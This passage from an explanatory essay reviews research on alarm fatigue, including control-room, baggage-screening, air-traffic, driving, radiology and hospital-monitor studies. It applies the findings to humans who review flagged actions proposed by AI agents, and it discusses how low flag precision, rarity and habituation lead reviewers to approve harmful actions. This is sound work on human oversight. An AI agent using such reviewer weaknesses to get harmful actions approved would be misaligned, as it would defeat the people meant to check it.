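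Checking took time, and participants in the three conditions with precision of 0.5 or less completed about 19% fewer orders than their counterparts in the first experiment. Manzey and colleagues call this over-checking. They note that participants accepted a 10% risk of reworking a good container when precision was 0.9, but checked almost every alarm to avoid a 10% risk of letting a bad one through when precision was 0.1, although the penalty for either error was two points. People may dislike missing a real problem more than acting needlessly, or they may find it easier to excuse an error made by following an alarm.

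A third experiment, with 60 participants, required two readings per check, which lengthened each check to about 14 seconds. Participants checked slightly less often, but the pattern across precision levels stayed the same. Only three of the 60 ignored more than 80% of alarms.

Extra work had a larger effect. In the fourth experiment, another 60 participants had the original eight-second check but also had to manage a multi-step coolant exchange. At a precision of 0.1, participants ignored most alarms, and three of the 12 people in that condition ignored more than 90%. At 0.3 and 0.5, checking was still the most common response. At 0.7, participants mostly followed the alarm without checking.

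Reviewing an agent's actions most resembles the condition in this last experiment with a precision of 0.1. The reviewer can inspect the command and the folder, has other work to do, and sees mostly false alarms. That condition was the only one where participants could check the alarms but ignored most of them.

These experiments are far from an exact match for reviewing agent actions. The flags in the earlier example have a precision of 3%, well below any tested here, and a thorough check may take an hour and still be inconclusive. If a reviewer has no practical way to check, the first experiment is the better comparison. None of the four experiments combined the longer check with the extra task. On the other hand, the participants were students playing for points, and a reviewer whose mistake could lose a company's database has much more reason to be careful.

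Doing nothing also has a different effect. In the simulation, an ignored container passed through, whereas a flagged agent action stays paused until someone decides. The equivalent of ignoring the alarm is approving the action without looking, which reviewers may be tempted to do because the agent is waiting.

### When checking doesn't settle the question

Airport screeners can check an alarm too, but the X-ray image doesn't always show whether the alarm is correct. *Automation reliability, human–machine system performance, and operator compliance* (Hügli, Merks and Schwaninger, 2020) tested 122 professional screeners on simulated baggage. Software drew red frames around areas that might contain explosives, and the screener decided whether the bag held a threat.

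CASRA's *Science & Security Issue 25* (2021) reports that screeners agreed with 48% of the alarms from software with a precision of 0.5, and with 28% and 32% of those from two other versions, both with a precision of 0.3. These rates track precision closely, but a perfectly attentive screener's rates would too. The same is true of approval rates for agents' actions.

One of the versions with a precision of 0.3 flagged 86% of explosives and 20% of harmless bags. Screeners who used it dismissed about half of its true alarms for bare explosives, which have no wires or detonator and often look like a harmless organic mass. But screeners could recognize the parts of complete bombs, and they found 79% to 88% of these across the three versions, even though one version flagged only 21%. They also agreed with true alarms more often than with false ones, so they weren't dismissing alarms at random.

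Hügli and colleagues interpret the dismissed alarms as a strong cry-wolf effect, but some screeners may instead have looked closely at the framed area and not recognized what was there. In either case, being able to inspect the area helped most when it contained something recognizable. Similarly, a command that wipes a production database is easy to recognize as dangerous, while one that deletes an apparently unused folder is harder to recognize, like the bare explosive.

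Both research groups suggest taking the decision away from the operator in some cases. Hügli and colleagues recommend clear instructions whenever precision is below 0.5, which CASRA specifies as sending every flagged bag to a second search. Airports could do that without extra staff if the software flagged about 5% of bags. Manzey and colleagues propose requiring operators to follow alarms where a miss is much worse than a false alarm. They give the example of pilots, who must follow every alert from their collision-avoidance system.

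### Compliance and reliance

False alarms can also change what people do when no alarm is sounding. In *Conceptual issues in the study of dynamic hazard warnings*, Meyer (2004) distinguished *compliance*, which means acting on an alarm, from *reliance*, which means staying passive as long as there isn't one. A reviewer complies by treating a flagged action as a possible danger, and relies on the detector by leaving unflagged actions alone.

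In Meyer's analysis, compliance and reliance should be independent. Compliance should depend only on the alarm's precision, and reliance only on how often the situation is safe when the alarm is silent. False alarms would then make people slower to act on alarms, but no less trusting when the alarm is silent.

Dixon, Wickens and McCarley (2006), in *On The Independence of Compliance and Reliance*, a report that became a journal article in 2007, tested how 32 students responded to alerts of differing reliability. Participants followed a moving target with a joystick while watching a gauge that took some mental arithmetic to read. The gauge went out of range, which counted as a failure, in 40 of 80 trials. One group had a voice alert that identified failures perfectly. A second group's alert caught every failure but also gave 32 false alarms, a precision of 56%. A third group's alert gave no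 false alarms but missed 32 of the 40 failures. The fourth group had no alert.

False alarms reduced compliance, as expected. Participants whose alert gave false alarms took 1.69 seconds on average to respond to a true alert, compared with 0.41 seconds for those with the perfect alert. They still agreed with 93% of true alerts, so false alarms mainly delayed their responses, probably because they read the gauge first. Participants whose alert often missed failures showed no such delay, responding to it in 0.37 seconds.

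But false alarms also reduced reliance. The alert that gave false alarms never missed a failure, so participants could safely have ignored the gauge whenever the alert was silent. They evidently kept checking the gauge, because their tracking suffered even when the alert was silent. Their average tracking error was 243, compared with 131 or less for participants with a perfect alert or none. They were also worse at telling real failures from normal readings than participants who had no alert.

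One possible explanation is interruption, since the false-alarm group heard 72 alerts and the perfect-alert group heard 40. Another is that people notice false alarms more easily than misses and conclude that the whole system is unreliable.

Neither explanation fits a later experiment by Wiczorek, Meyer and Guenzler (2012), in *On the Relation Between Reliance and Compliance*. Sixty students searched blurred images for the digit 3 after seeing a red cue, which warned of a target, or a green cue, which indicated none. Every trial in the relevant blocks had a cue, so the number of interruptions was constant, and feedback after each trial made both kinds of error equally visible. When the red cue's precision was 0.75 instead of 0.95, participants no longer relied on the green cue, although it was right 90% of the time in both conditions. Making the green cue less accurate did not affect compliance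 with the red one.

Manzey and colleagues saw no sign that false alarms reduced reliance. But they changed the accuracy of red and green lights together, and they say they did not design the experiments to test this question. On balance, Meyer's claim seems half right, because misses do not affect compliance but false alarms can reduce both compliance and reliance.

A reviewer who sees many false flags might therefore start checking unflagged actions too. This could catch some harmful actions that the detector missed, a possibility that the formula for the system catch rate leaves out. But it would rarely be a good use of time. In the earlier example, four of the 9,485 unflagged actions were harmful, so the reviewer would check about 2,400 unflagged actions for each harmful one, compared with about 32 flagged ones.

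### Evidence from roads and air traffic control

Studies of drivers give mixed results. In *False Alarm Effects in Early Warnings for Emergency Vehicles*, drivers who had received a false alarm were slower to move over for an emergency vehicle than those who had received only true ones. A second false alarm made no further difference. *Can unreliable auditory hazard warnings help the driver?* reports that participants ignored warning sounds whether or not the sounds were fairly reliable, and cites simulator studies in which drivers complied with warnings about equally often at different false-alarm rates.

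Small changes in precision may matter less than the information an alarm gives. Insurance Journal's *How ‘Crying Wolf’ in Bad Weather Warnings Erodes Public Compliance* (2015) describes an experiment on when to salt roads against ice. Participants followed the advice less often when 68% of the recommendations to salt were false alarms than when 64% were, but adding the probability of freezing to the forecast improved compliance and decisions more than reducing false alarms did.

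The best evidence against a general cry-wolf effect comes from air traffic control. *False alerts in air traffic control conflict alerting system* (Wickens, Rice and colleagues, 2009) examined 495 alerts warning controllers that two aircraft might come too close. Of these, 45% were false. Controllers at centers with more false alerts left more alerts unanswered, but the researchers found no evidence that they ignored true alerts or responded to them more slowly.

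Air traffic controllers often don't need the conflict alerts they receive. *Human Factors Analysis of Safety Alerts in Air Traffic Control* (Allendoerfer, Friedman-Berg and Pai, 2007), a study for the US Federal Aviation Administration, compared alerts with recordings of what controllers told pilots. In the centers that handle aircraft between airports, controllers didn't respond to 62% of conflict alerts, and none of those cases involved an operational error. When controllers did respond to a conflict, they had acted before the alert 67% of the time. The researchers estimated that at least 81% of conflict alerts were unnecessary, including many that were technically correct but gave the controller no new information. They warned that so many unnecessary alerts could make controllers respond poorly to a real one.

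Air traffic controllers follow the aircraft on radar the whole time, so they can judge an alert against what they already know. A reviewer who handles flags from many agents probably hasn't followed any of them, and has to work out the situation after the flag arrives. Wickens and colleagues found that even controllers complied less with alerts about conflicts that were hard to visualize.

These alerts were also far more precise than an agent's flags are likely to be, since 55% of them were true. *The impacts of systematic false alarms on air traffic controllers’ situation awareness* (2024) reports much lower precision in upper airspace over West Africa, where experts reviewed 315 conflict alerts from an 11-month period and classified 313 as false, a precision of 0.6%. The American findings are a poor guide to how controllers would respond to alerts like those.

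## Why reviewers miss harmful cases they do look at

A reviewer who opens every flag can still approve a harmful action. The airport screeners who dismissed half of the true alarms for bare explosives had the X-ray image in front of them. The word "fatigue", which people often use to explain such misses, covers at least three processes with different causes.

The *prevalence effect* means that people miss a target more often because targets are rare, even while they are looking for it. It doesn't require fatigue, so it can affect a reviewer in the first minutes of the day. The *vigilance decrement* is a decline in detection over a period of monitoring, so a fresh reviewer should start well and get worse. *Habituation* is a weaker response to something a person has encountered many times, whether over an hour or a month.

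| Process | Misses rise when | Detection should recover with |
|---|---|---|
| Prevalence effect | harmful cases become rarer | a run of harmful cases |
| Vigilance decrement | the watch gets longer | a break |
| Habituation | the person has seen more prompts that look alike | prompts that look different, and partly with a night's rest |

### How rarity alone can cause misses

In *Rare items often missed in visual searches*, Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005) asked people to look for targets in pictures somewhat like airport baggage scans. Fleck and Mitroff (2007) report in *Rare Targets Are Rarely Missed in Correctable Search* that these participants missed 7% of the targets when half of the pictures contained one, but 30% when only 1% did. Wolfe and colleagues thought that people speed up after a run of pictures without targets, until they stop searching sooner than it usually takes to find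 one.

Signal detection theory, a standard model of decisions based on uncertain evidence, offers a second explanation. Suppose that a reviewer reads each flagged action and forms an impression of how dangerous it looks, represented by a number *x*. For harmless actions, *x* follows a bell curve with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. For harmful actions, the curve has the same standard deviation but a higher average, *d′* (pronounced "d-prime"), which measures how well the reviewer can tell harmful actions from harmless ones. The curves overlap, so some harmless actions look more dangerous than some harmful ones. The reviewer rejects an action if *x* is above a cutoff *c*, called the criterion.

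The best place for the criterion depends on how common harmful cases are and what each error costs. Let *p* be the share of reviewed actions that are harmful, *M* the cost of approving a harmful action and *R* the cost of rejecting a harmless one. Rejecting is the better choice when

P(harmful given *x*) × *M* > P(harmless given *x*) × *R*

By Bayes' rule, the odds that an action is harmful given *x* are *p*/(1 − *p*) times the likelihood ratio, which for these two curves is e^(*d′x* − *d′*²/2). Setting the two sides equal and solving for *x* gives the optimal criterion:

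*c* = *d′*/2 + (1/*d′*) × ln[(1 − *p*)/*p* × *R*/*M*]

For someone who reviews only flagged actions, *p* is the precision of the flags, not the base rate of harm among all proposed actions. The table applies the formula to a reviewer with a *d′* of 2. The 3% rows use the earlier example, in which 16 of 515 flags were for harmful actions.

| Share of flags that are harmful | Cost of a miss compared with a wrong rejection | Criterion | Harmful actions rejected | Harmless actions rejected |
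|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | equal | 1.00 | 84% | 16% |
| 3% | equal | 2.72 | 24% | 0.3% |
| 3% | 31 times | 1.00 | 84% | 16% |
| 3% | 500 times | −0.39 | 99% | 65% |

The reviewer's ability is the same in every row. But if the two errors are weighted equally, the share of harmful actions the reviewer stops falls from 84% (about 13 of 16) when half of the flagged cases are harmful to 24% (about 4 of 16) when 3% are.

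Moving the criterion makes sense for a reviewer who wants to be right as often as possible. With the old criterion, the reviewer would make about 82 errors on the 515 flags, nearly all wrong rejections. With the new one, the total drops to about 14, but 12 of those are harmful actions the reviewer approves. If a miss is 500 times as bad as a wrong rejection, the best policy would mean rejecting 65% of harmless flags. A real reviewer would probably investigate doubtful cases further instead, which this simple model doesn't allow.

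In practice, a target's rarity seems to influence people more than the consequences of missing it do. *Graded prioritisation of targets in search* reports that when reward and prevalence conflicted, prevalence had the stronger effect on performance. Higher rewards for some targets still helped people find the rare ones.

*Varying target prevalence reveals two dissociable decision criteria in visual search* (Wolfe and Van Wert, 2010) reports evidence for both explanations. As targets became rarer or more common, participants' criterion changed, and so did the time they took to decide that a target was absent, but their *d′* did not change. Wolfe and Van Wert concluded that prevalence affects both how much evidence people demand before calling an item a target and how soon they stop looking. A reviewer might likewise approve a suspicious command because harmful ones are rare, or stop checking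 before opening the file that contains the problem.

### Slips of the finger

Some misses in these experiments had a simpler cause. Fleck and Mitroff asked 20 young adults to find a tool among up to 18 blurred gray objects. Half the participants could press a key to correct their previous answer. The table shows the share of tools that each group missed.

| Share of pictures with a tool | Missed, no corrections possible | Missed, after corrections |
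|---|---|---|
| 50% | 10% | 4% |
| 10% | 19% | 10% |
| 2% | 31% | 10% |

Participants had often noticed the tool but had already pressed the key for "absent". About 94% of their corrections were for misses. Fleck and Mitroff concluded that low prevalence may not be a general cause of high miss rates. They doubted that it explained missed tumors, because radiologists spend 30 to 90 seconds on a scan, while participants in their study answered in under three seconds. They also cited a laboratory study of radiologists by Gur and colleagues (2003) that found no significant effect of prevalence on accuracy.

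But that study measured accuracy by AUROC, which can stay the same even if a reader's criterion moves and the reader misses many more tumors. When Gur and colleagues reanalyzed the data in 2008, they found that readers' confidence ratings had changed with prevalence, as we would expect if their criterion had moved.

### Mammograms and malicious emails

Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, slipped 100 mammograms, 50 with cancer and 50 without, into a hospital's normal screening workload over nine months. Each case was read by one of 14 radiologists, and none reported recognizing a case as a test. The added cases raised the share of mammograms with cancer from about 0.3% to only about 1%. Nine months after this phase ended, six of the same radiologists read all 100 cases in a laboratory session of about three hours, where the share with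 cancer was 50%.

The radiologists missed 30% of the cancers in the clinic but 12% in the laboratory. They wrongly reported an abnormality in 20% of the healthy cases in the clinic and 27% in the laboratory, a difference that could be due to chance. Each of the 15 cancers missed in the clinic was found by at least one of the six laboratory readers, and seven were found by all six.

The two phases also differed in setting, and the laboratory readers knew they were in a study. Evans and colleagues argue that motivation should have been higher in the clinic, where the patients seemed real. The radiologists would have noticed if the clinic had run at 50% prevalence.

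A shift in criterion doesn't seem to explain the whole difference. The laboratory results imply a *d′* of about 1.8. If the radiologists had changed only their criterion, just enough to lower false positives from 27% to 20%, they would still have found about 83% of the cancers in the clinic, but they found 70%. They may have stopped searching sooner there, or the setting may have mattered. With only 50 cancers, some of the gap could also be chance.

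Prevalence matters less when targets are easy to recognize. *Visual Search of Experts in Medical Image Reading* found no rise in misses for rare lesions, even among novices, and suggests the task may have been too easy. Under the formula, if a reviewer's *d′* were 4 instead of 2, the drop in precision from 50% to 3% would reduce the share of harmful actions stopped only from 98% to 87%.

How often each type of target appears also matters. *The ultra-rare-item effect* (2014) analyzed results from a baggage-screening game with 78 kinds of forbidden item. Players found 92% of the items that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*. A reviewer who regularly catches dangerous deletions may therefore still miss a rare kind of harm, such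 as a changed payment address.

*Hacking The Human* (Sawyer and Hancock, 2018) describes the experiment closest to reviewing an agent's actions. Each participant handled 300 email interactions, of which 1%, 5% or 20% were attacks. Attacks were significantly more likely to succeed at the 1% rate, and accuracy fell roughly with the logarithm of the attack rate. Sawyer and Hancock call this a "prevalence paradox", because automation that removes most attacks makes the human operator more likely to miss the rest. The evidence is thin because all 33 participants were students, as the security company Kaspersky points out, and those at the 1% rate each saw only three attacks.

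Rarity can also have the opposite effect. Levari and colleagues (2018) found that as threatening faces or unethical research proposals became rarer, people began to call milder examples threatening or unethical. Reviewers who reacted this way would reject more harmless actions and miss fewer harmful ones. Cox (2026), in *The low-prevalence effect vs. prevalence induced concept change*, examines whether feedback explains which effect appears. Feedback can't be the whole explanation, because Fleck and Mitroff gave none and their participants still missed more of the rare targets.

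### Getting worse over a long watch

In 1948 Norman Mackworth showed that people watching for occasional brief signals detect fewer of them as time passes, a decline known as the vigilance decrement. According to Klein and Feltmate's review in *The vigilance decrement* (2025), a phone call, a half-hour break or feedback on performance could reduce or remove the decline, but urging people to pay attention did nothing.

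Psychologists still disagree about why people detect fewer signals during a long watch. *Advances in vigilance research* (Lupiáñez, Luna and Smilek, 2026) calls this a central question after more than 75 years of work. People may become less able to tell signals from other events, demand stronger evidence before responding, or stop paying attention altogether for a time. Detections fall in much the same way in each case, so *Beyond detection rate* (Skinner and Giesbrecht, 2025) argues against relying on detection rates alone.

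A 1995 meta-analysis of 138 experimental conditions found that a real loss of ability was common. Thomson and colleagues later challenged such findings. If people become more reluctant to respond, both correct detections and false alarms should fall, but false alarms in most vigilance tasks are already near zero. Only detections can then fall much, which appears as a loss of ability when researchers apply the standard formulas. In Thomson and colleagues' experiment, participants read words and responded to those that named a four-legged animal. When the researchers added similar but wrong words, such as animals without four legs, to produce more false alarms, they found a change in how readily participants responded but no loss of ability. Klein and Feltmate accept that this artifact exists but think it would go too far to dismiss all losses of ability.

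More recent studies fit models that estimate each cause separately. McCarley and Yamani (2021), in *Psychometric Curves Reveal Three Mechanisms of Vigilance Decrement*, found evidence for all three in a visual task with 99 young adults. A reanalysis of data from 553 people, *Changes in Response Criterion and Lapse Rate as General Mechanisms*, instead pointed to criterion changes and lapses. A preregistered replication by Inman, Sato and colleagues (2023), *Bias and Lapses Control Vigilance Decrement but Not Sensitivity, Again*, did too. *A Computational Cognitive Model of the Vigilance Decrement* (2025) argues for such models on the grounds that the most popular theory, in which watching uses up a limited mental resource, is qualitative and vague.

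Gyles, Yamani and McCarley, in *Computational Modeling Reveals Minimal Vigilance Changes in a Cognitive Monitoring Task*, applied such a model to a task that required reading numbers. The 180 participants whose data they analyzed imagined that they were cybersecurity officers. Every 1.5 seconds they saw four readings of server activity, and they pressed a key if the set looked malicious, as 20% of the sets were. In the model, a person is either attentive and compares the evidence with a criterion, or has lapsed and guesses:

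P(report) = (1 − *L*) × P(report when attentive) + *L* × *G*

Between the first and last four minutes of a 12-minute watch, the share of trials on which attention had lapsed (*L*) rose from 5% to 7%, and the chance of guessing "malicious" during a lapse (*G*) fell from 70% to 56%. But participants also got better at judging the numbers, and their detection rate fell by only about one percentage point, which could be due to chance. The watch was short and malicious readings were common, so this result is weak evidence about a whole day of looking for rare cases.

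Lapses may also explain part of the prevalence effect. In *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026) measured how often 60 people's minds wandered as they searched for targets that appeared in either 10% or 50% of trials. They attribute most misses of rare targets to mind wandering. If they are right, a deliberate trade-off between errors may explain less of a reviewer's misses than the formula implies.

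### Prompts that look alike

In habituation, the brain compares a prompt with its memory of earlier ones and processes it less if they match. *How Polymorphic Warnings Reduce Habituation in the Brain*, by Anderson, Kirwan and colleagues, reports a brain-imaging experiment in which activity in visual areas dropped sharply the second time people saw a security warning and kept falling with further exposures.

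Vance, Jenkins and colleagues (2018), in *Tuning Out Security Warnings*, followed the process for longer. They scanned the brains of 15 people on five consecutive days and tracked their eyes as they viewed 40 warnings four times a day each. Half of the warnings always looked the same, while the others changed in color, symbol or animation. Brain responses and eye movements declined within each day and across the week, but partly recovered overnight. The decline was smaller for the warnings that changed.

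People who look less at a warning may still heed it, so the same researchers ran a field study on people's own phones. For three weeks, 102 students each installed and rated three apps every weekday from an app store the researchers had built. Before each installation, a warning listed the permissions the app requested. The researchers had told participants to reject any app that requested one of four risky permissions, such as deleting photos or charging purchases to their credit card, and had tested them on those four permissions.

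At first, participants rejected 87% of the risky apps. After three weeks, those who saw identical-looking warnings rejected 55%, while those whose warnings changed in appearance rejected 76%.

Rarity can't explain this drop, because about 37% of the warnings listed a risky permission. Long periods of monitoring can't explain it either, because participants saw fewer than five warnings a day. Participants may have learned that installing a risky app had no visible consequences, while rejecting one meant finding another, but this was true for both groups, so it doesn't explain why changing the warnings' appearance helped. Habituation probably accounts for at least part of the decline.

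People who are habituated to a prompt can also miss a change in what it says. Vance and colleagues describe an experiment by Bravo-Lillo and colleagues (2013), who showed people the same dialog box many times in quick succession and then changed its text. Only 14% noticed the change immediately.

### What should carry over to agent actions

The shift in criterion is among the findings most likely to apply to people reviewing agents, because it requires only ambiguous evidence and rare harmful cases, not pictures. In the email experiment, which involved reading, people missed attacks more often when attacks were rare. The flags in the earlier example have a precision of 3%, which falls between that experiment's attack rates of 1% and 5%. The size of the effect is much less certain, since it depends on how clearly a harmful action stands out.

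Failures to spot an object in a cluttered image are less relevant to a one-line command than to a long code change in which the reviewer has to find one dangerous line. Stopping the search too soon could be a problem in either case, because the evidence that a folder is still in use may be several files away from the command that deletes it.

The slips that Fleck and Mitroff found depend on speed and repetition. They seem likely when a reviewer approves dozens of actions with the same key. A correction key would help only if the system waited a moment before acting, because an agent that can wipe a database in nine seconds may have finished by the time the reviewer notices the mistake.

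The vigilance decrement is the least likely to carry over in its classic form. *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception* points out that the signal disappears within moments in most vigilance experiments, whereas a medical image stays on the screen until the reader moves on. A paused action also stays available until the reviewer decides on it. Klein and Feltmate report that the attention researcher Donald Broadbent concluded in 1971 that detections don't decline when signals remain visible. Also, 103 flags spread over an eight-hour day arrive nearly five minutes apart, with other work in between. A decline over time is more plausible for someone who watches an agent's commands scroll past and must interrupt the dangerous ones, or who clears a backlog of several hundred flags in one sitting.

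Habituation should carry over well to approval prompts, because they usually share one layout and differ only in a line or two of text. Participants in the field study saw about 71 warnings in three weeks, fewer than the reviewer in the earlier example handles in a day. Their task was also easier in one respect, because they only had to check for four permissions they had memorized. A reviewer of agent actions has no such list and has to work out what damage each command could do.

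## Hospital alarms

Nurses have worked for decades with monitors whose alarms are mostly false or unimportant, and a patient can die if a nurse misses an alarm that matters. This danger is usually called *alarm fatigue*, a weaker or slower response to alarms after exposure to many that called for no action. Researchers have counted hospital alarms in great detail but have seldom timed nurses' responses. The two video studies that timed them reached different conclusions about whether a run of needless alarms delays the response to the next one.

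### False alarms and alarms that need no response

A bedside monitor tracks a patient's heart rhythm, breathing, blood pressure and blood oxygen through electrodes and other sensors. It raises an alarm when a measurement crosses a set limit, when its software detects an abnormal heart rhythm, or when a sensor fails.

An alarm is false if the patient isn't in the state that the monitor indicates. For example, brushing one's teeth can shake the electrodes enough to produce what looks like a dangerous heart rhythm. An alarm can also be true but unimportant, as when a patient's heart rate stays slightly above the limit and the doctors already know. Both kinds are *non-actionable*. The international standard for medical alarms, which *Developing a Scalable Annotation Method for Large Datasets* cites, defines an actionable alarm as one that calls for an intervention within a set time to prevent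 or counteract a decline in the patient's condition.

Drew, Harris and colleagues (2014), in *Insights into the Problem of Alarm Fatigue with Physiologic Monitor Devices*, recorded every monitor alarm for 31 days in five adult intensive care units at the University of California, San Francisco. The units had 77 beds and treated 461 patients, whose monitors produced 2,558,760 alarms. Most appeared only as text on a screen, but 381,560 made a sound. That is 187 per bed per day, or about one every eight minutes.

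Four nurse researchers judged 12,671 alarms for six abnormal heart rhythms and found that 88.8% were false, so precision was about 11%. One patient with weak heart signals accounted for 45% of these alarms. Even if all of that patient's alarms were false, about 80% of the rest were too.

Far fewer than 11% of these alarms warranted treatment. The monitors raised 3,861 alarms for ventricular tachycardia, a fast rhythm that starts in the heart's lower chambers, and 502 of them were true. Of those, 334 came from one patient whose implanted device ended each episode automatically. Only 12 of the other 168 were for episodes that lasted at least 30 seconds, the length at which guidelines recommend treatment. All 12 episodes were life-threatening, and five of the six patients involved died. Precision for this alarm was therefore 13% counting every true alarm, but 0.3% counting only those that warranted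 treatment.

The hospital's own settings caused some of the alarms. Guidelines recommend no treatment for accelerated ventricular rhythm, a milder disturbance, and the manufacturer had set its alarm to display without sound. The hospital had made it audible, and it sounded 4,361 times in the month. One patient's heart rate averaged 130 to 135 beats per minute, while the default limit was 130. Nobody adjusted the limit, and that patient's monitor averaged 211 alarms an hour, counting silent ones, over a six-day stay.

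Drew and colleagues' data show that nurses had plenty of reason to become fatigued, but not whether they did, because the study did not measure how nurses responded to the alarms.

### Do needless alarms slow the next response?

Bonafide and colleagues (2015), in *Association between exposure to nonactionable physiologic monitor alarms and response time*, used video to measure how quickly nurses responded to alarms. They put up to six small cameras in patients' rooms at a children's hospital and filmed 36 nurses caring for 40 patients, for a total of 210 hours. Half of the sessions took place in intensive care and half on a general ward. The researchers timed only potentially critical alarms that sounded when no clinician was in the room, from the start of the alarm until the nurse entered or looked in through a window or door.

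In intensive care, 76% of the alarms about patients' conditions were true, but only 13% were actionable. On the ward, 39% were true and 1% were actionable.

The researchers then counted how many non-actionable alarms the same patient's monitor had produced in the previous two hours. The table gives response times in minutes. The last column comes from a statistical model fitted to all the response times.

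| Unit | Earlier non-actionable alarms | Alarms timed | Half answered within | Three-quarters answered within | Modeled response time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intensive care | 0–29 | 70 | 1.6 | 8.0 | 2.8 |
| Intensive care | 30–79 | 122 | 6.3 | 17.8 | 5.3 |
| Intensive care | 80 or more | 27 | 16.0 | 28.4 | 8.5 |
| Ward | 0–29 | 159 | 9.8 | 17.8 | 7.7 |
| Ward | 30–79 | 211 | 11.6 | 22.4 | 11.5 |
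| Ward | 80 or more | 58 | 8.3 | 57.6 | 15.6 |

The modeled response time tripled in intensive care and doubled on the ward from the lowest group to the highest. In the ward's raw data, the median response time in the highest group was 8.3 minutes, slightly shorter than in the lowest group, but a quarter of the highest group's alarms waited almost an hour or longer. Fatigue may have greatly delayed some responses on the ward while leaving many about as fast as usual.

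The sample was too small to adjust for nurses' workload, patients' age, or how ill patients were. A nurse who has already checked a patient several times in two hours may also have good reason to let the next alarm wait. Bonafide and colleagues say only that alarm fatigue may explain their findings.

Their second study was larger and did adjust for such factors. According to Healio's *Nurse response time to alarms varies based on intuition* (2017), it covered 100 patients and 38 nurses at the Children's Hospital of Philadelphia, and 50 of the 11,745 alarms were actionable, a precision of 0.4%. The number of non-actionable alarms in the previous two hours had no effect on response time, so the earlier association may have come from differences among patients or workloads. However, a two-hour window could not detect a habit formed over years.

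Other factors also affected how quickly nurses responded. The adjusted median response time was 10.4 minutes, but only 1.2 minutes for alarms that signaled a lethal heart rhythm. Nurses took 3.5 minutes if they had only one patient and 10.6 if they had several. They took 5.5 minutes if the patient had already had an alarm that needed intervention and 10.7 if not. They were also slower when a family member was in the room.

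Children's Hospital of Philadelphia's *How Can We Improve Nurse Response Times to Bedside Alarms?* reports that nurses with less than a year of experience took 4.4 minutes to respond to alarms, while the others took 8.8. Responses also became slightly slower with each hour of a shift. Both results are consistent with alarm fatigue, but experienced nurses may be better at judging which alarms can wait, as may nurses near the end of a shift, who know their patients better than they did at the start.

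Nurses responded to actionable alarms in under one minute on average, even though only about one alarm in 235 was actionable. By contrast, people in the control-room experiments who had no way to check an alarm mostly ignored alarms whose precision was 10%. Bonafide and colleagues think that nurses use what they know about the patient and the type of alarm to judge intuitively how likely an alarm is to be life-threatening. Some of the difference may come from how the researchers sorted the alarms, because an alarm that a nurse answers at once is more likely to end in an intervention than one that stops by itself ten minutes later. The 2015 study limited this problem by also counting alarms that staff missed but should have acted on.

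Sowan and Reed, however, in a commentary quoted in Fierce Healthcare's *Alarm fatigue*, called the study's long response times "astonishing" for a leading children's hospital and expected worse at hospitals with fewer resources. The study included only 50 actionable alarms, too few to rule out that nurses occasionally misjudge one, and a single late response to a failing heart can be fatal.

### What nurses give as their reasons

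In *Nurse Responses to Physiologic Monitor Alarms on a General Pediatric Unit* (2019), observers followed nine nurses on a children's ward for 61 patient-hours and recorded how they explained 207 responses to alarms, including decisions to do nothing. For 67% of the alarms that nurses heard from outside the room, they decided without checking further not to respond. Their most common reason was reassuring context, such as a medical team already being with the patient. Most of their reasons were clinical factors like this rather than a belief that the alarm was false. They considered an intervention necessary in only 14 cases.

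This suggests that much of what looks like fatigue to an observer is a decision. But people who explain their choices to an observer probably think harder about them than usual, and they may prefer reasons that sound professional. The study also left out the alarms most relevant to fatigue. Observers counted an alarm only if the nurse mentioned it aloud, and they recorded responses to just 36% of the alarms that the monitors logged. Nurses may not have heard the others, or may have stopped noticing them. The study therefore gives good evidence that nurses often have reasons for ignoring an alarm, but it tells us almost nothing about alarms they didn't notice.

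Such reasons depend on knowing the patient, just as air traffic controllers could judge an alert because they had been following the aircraft. For example, a nurse who has just left a sleeping child can often guess why an oxygen sensor has lost its signal.

### Reminders and drug warnings

Doctors also get alerts on their screens. Ancker, Edwards and colleagues (2017), in *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue*, analyzed three and a half years of records from 112 doctors and nurse practitioners at primary care clinics in and around New York City. The clinics' software showed them 1.27 million reminders about recommended care, such as vaccinations, and 326,000 warnings about drug interactions and allergies. The typical clinician accepted 19% of the reminders. Clinicians accepted less than 1% of the drug warnings, dismissed the rest and went ahead.

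A doctor may have good reason to override a drug alert, such as knowing that the patient has taken the two drugs together safely for years. Ancker and colleagues note that overrides are often justified, though some have led to serious harm when the doctor missed something important.

The study used the records to test two explanations for low acceptance of alerts. If clinicians were overloaded, acceptance should fall with more work, more complicated work and more uninformative alerts. If they were becoming desensitized, acceptance of a new alert should start high and then decline.

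Clinicians' workload, measured in patients or visits, made no difference to whether they accepted reminders. But each additional reminder per visit lowered the likelihood of accepting any one of them by 30%. Acceptance also fell by 10% for each increase of five percentage points in the share of reminders that the same clinician had already seen for the same patient that year. Acceptance of six newly introduced reminders did not decline over time, so the researchers found no evidence of desensitization. The phone users described earlier did become less careful as they saw more warnings, but they also saw the same few risks repeatedly.

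The effect of additional reminders may have little to do with attention. The median clinician got 3.2 reminders per visit. A doctor who reads every reminder carefully but has time to act on only one per visit will accept one in three when there are three reminders and one in four when there are four. That is a 25% drop, close to the 30% drop in the data.

The result for repeated reminders is more useful for judging precision. The researchers could not review more than a million alerts by hand, so they used repeats as a proxy for uninformative alerts. Clinicians who saw more repeats accepted fewer reminders, even after the analysis adjusted for reminders per visit. But if repeats are less useful, even a careful clinician would accept fewer of them. To show that attention had suffered, the researchers would have needed to find that clinicians with many repeats also dismissed more of the important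 reminders.

Other research on this question is mixed. Ancker and colleagues cite a systematic review that found no relationship across studies between the number of alerts and the share that clinicians overrode. They also cite a study in which the response rate to alerts about recruiting patients for a clinical trial fell from about 50% to 35% over 36 weeks.

### What happened when hospitals cut alarms

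Hospitals can reduce non-actionable alarms in several ways. Fresh electrodes and better skin preparation target false alarms, while wider alarm limits and longer delays mostly remove true alarms that need no response. Staff can also customize the limits for each patient.

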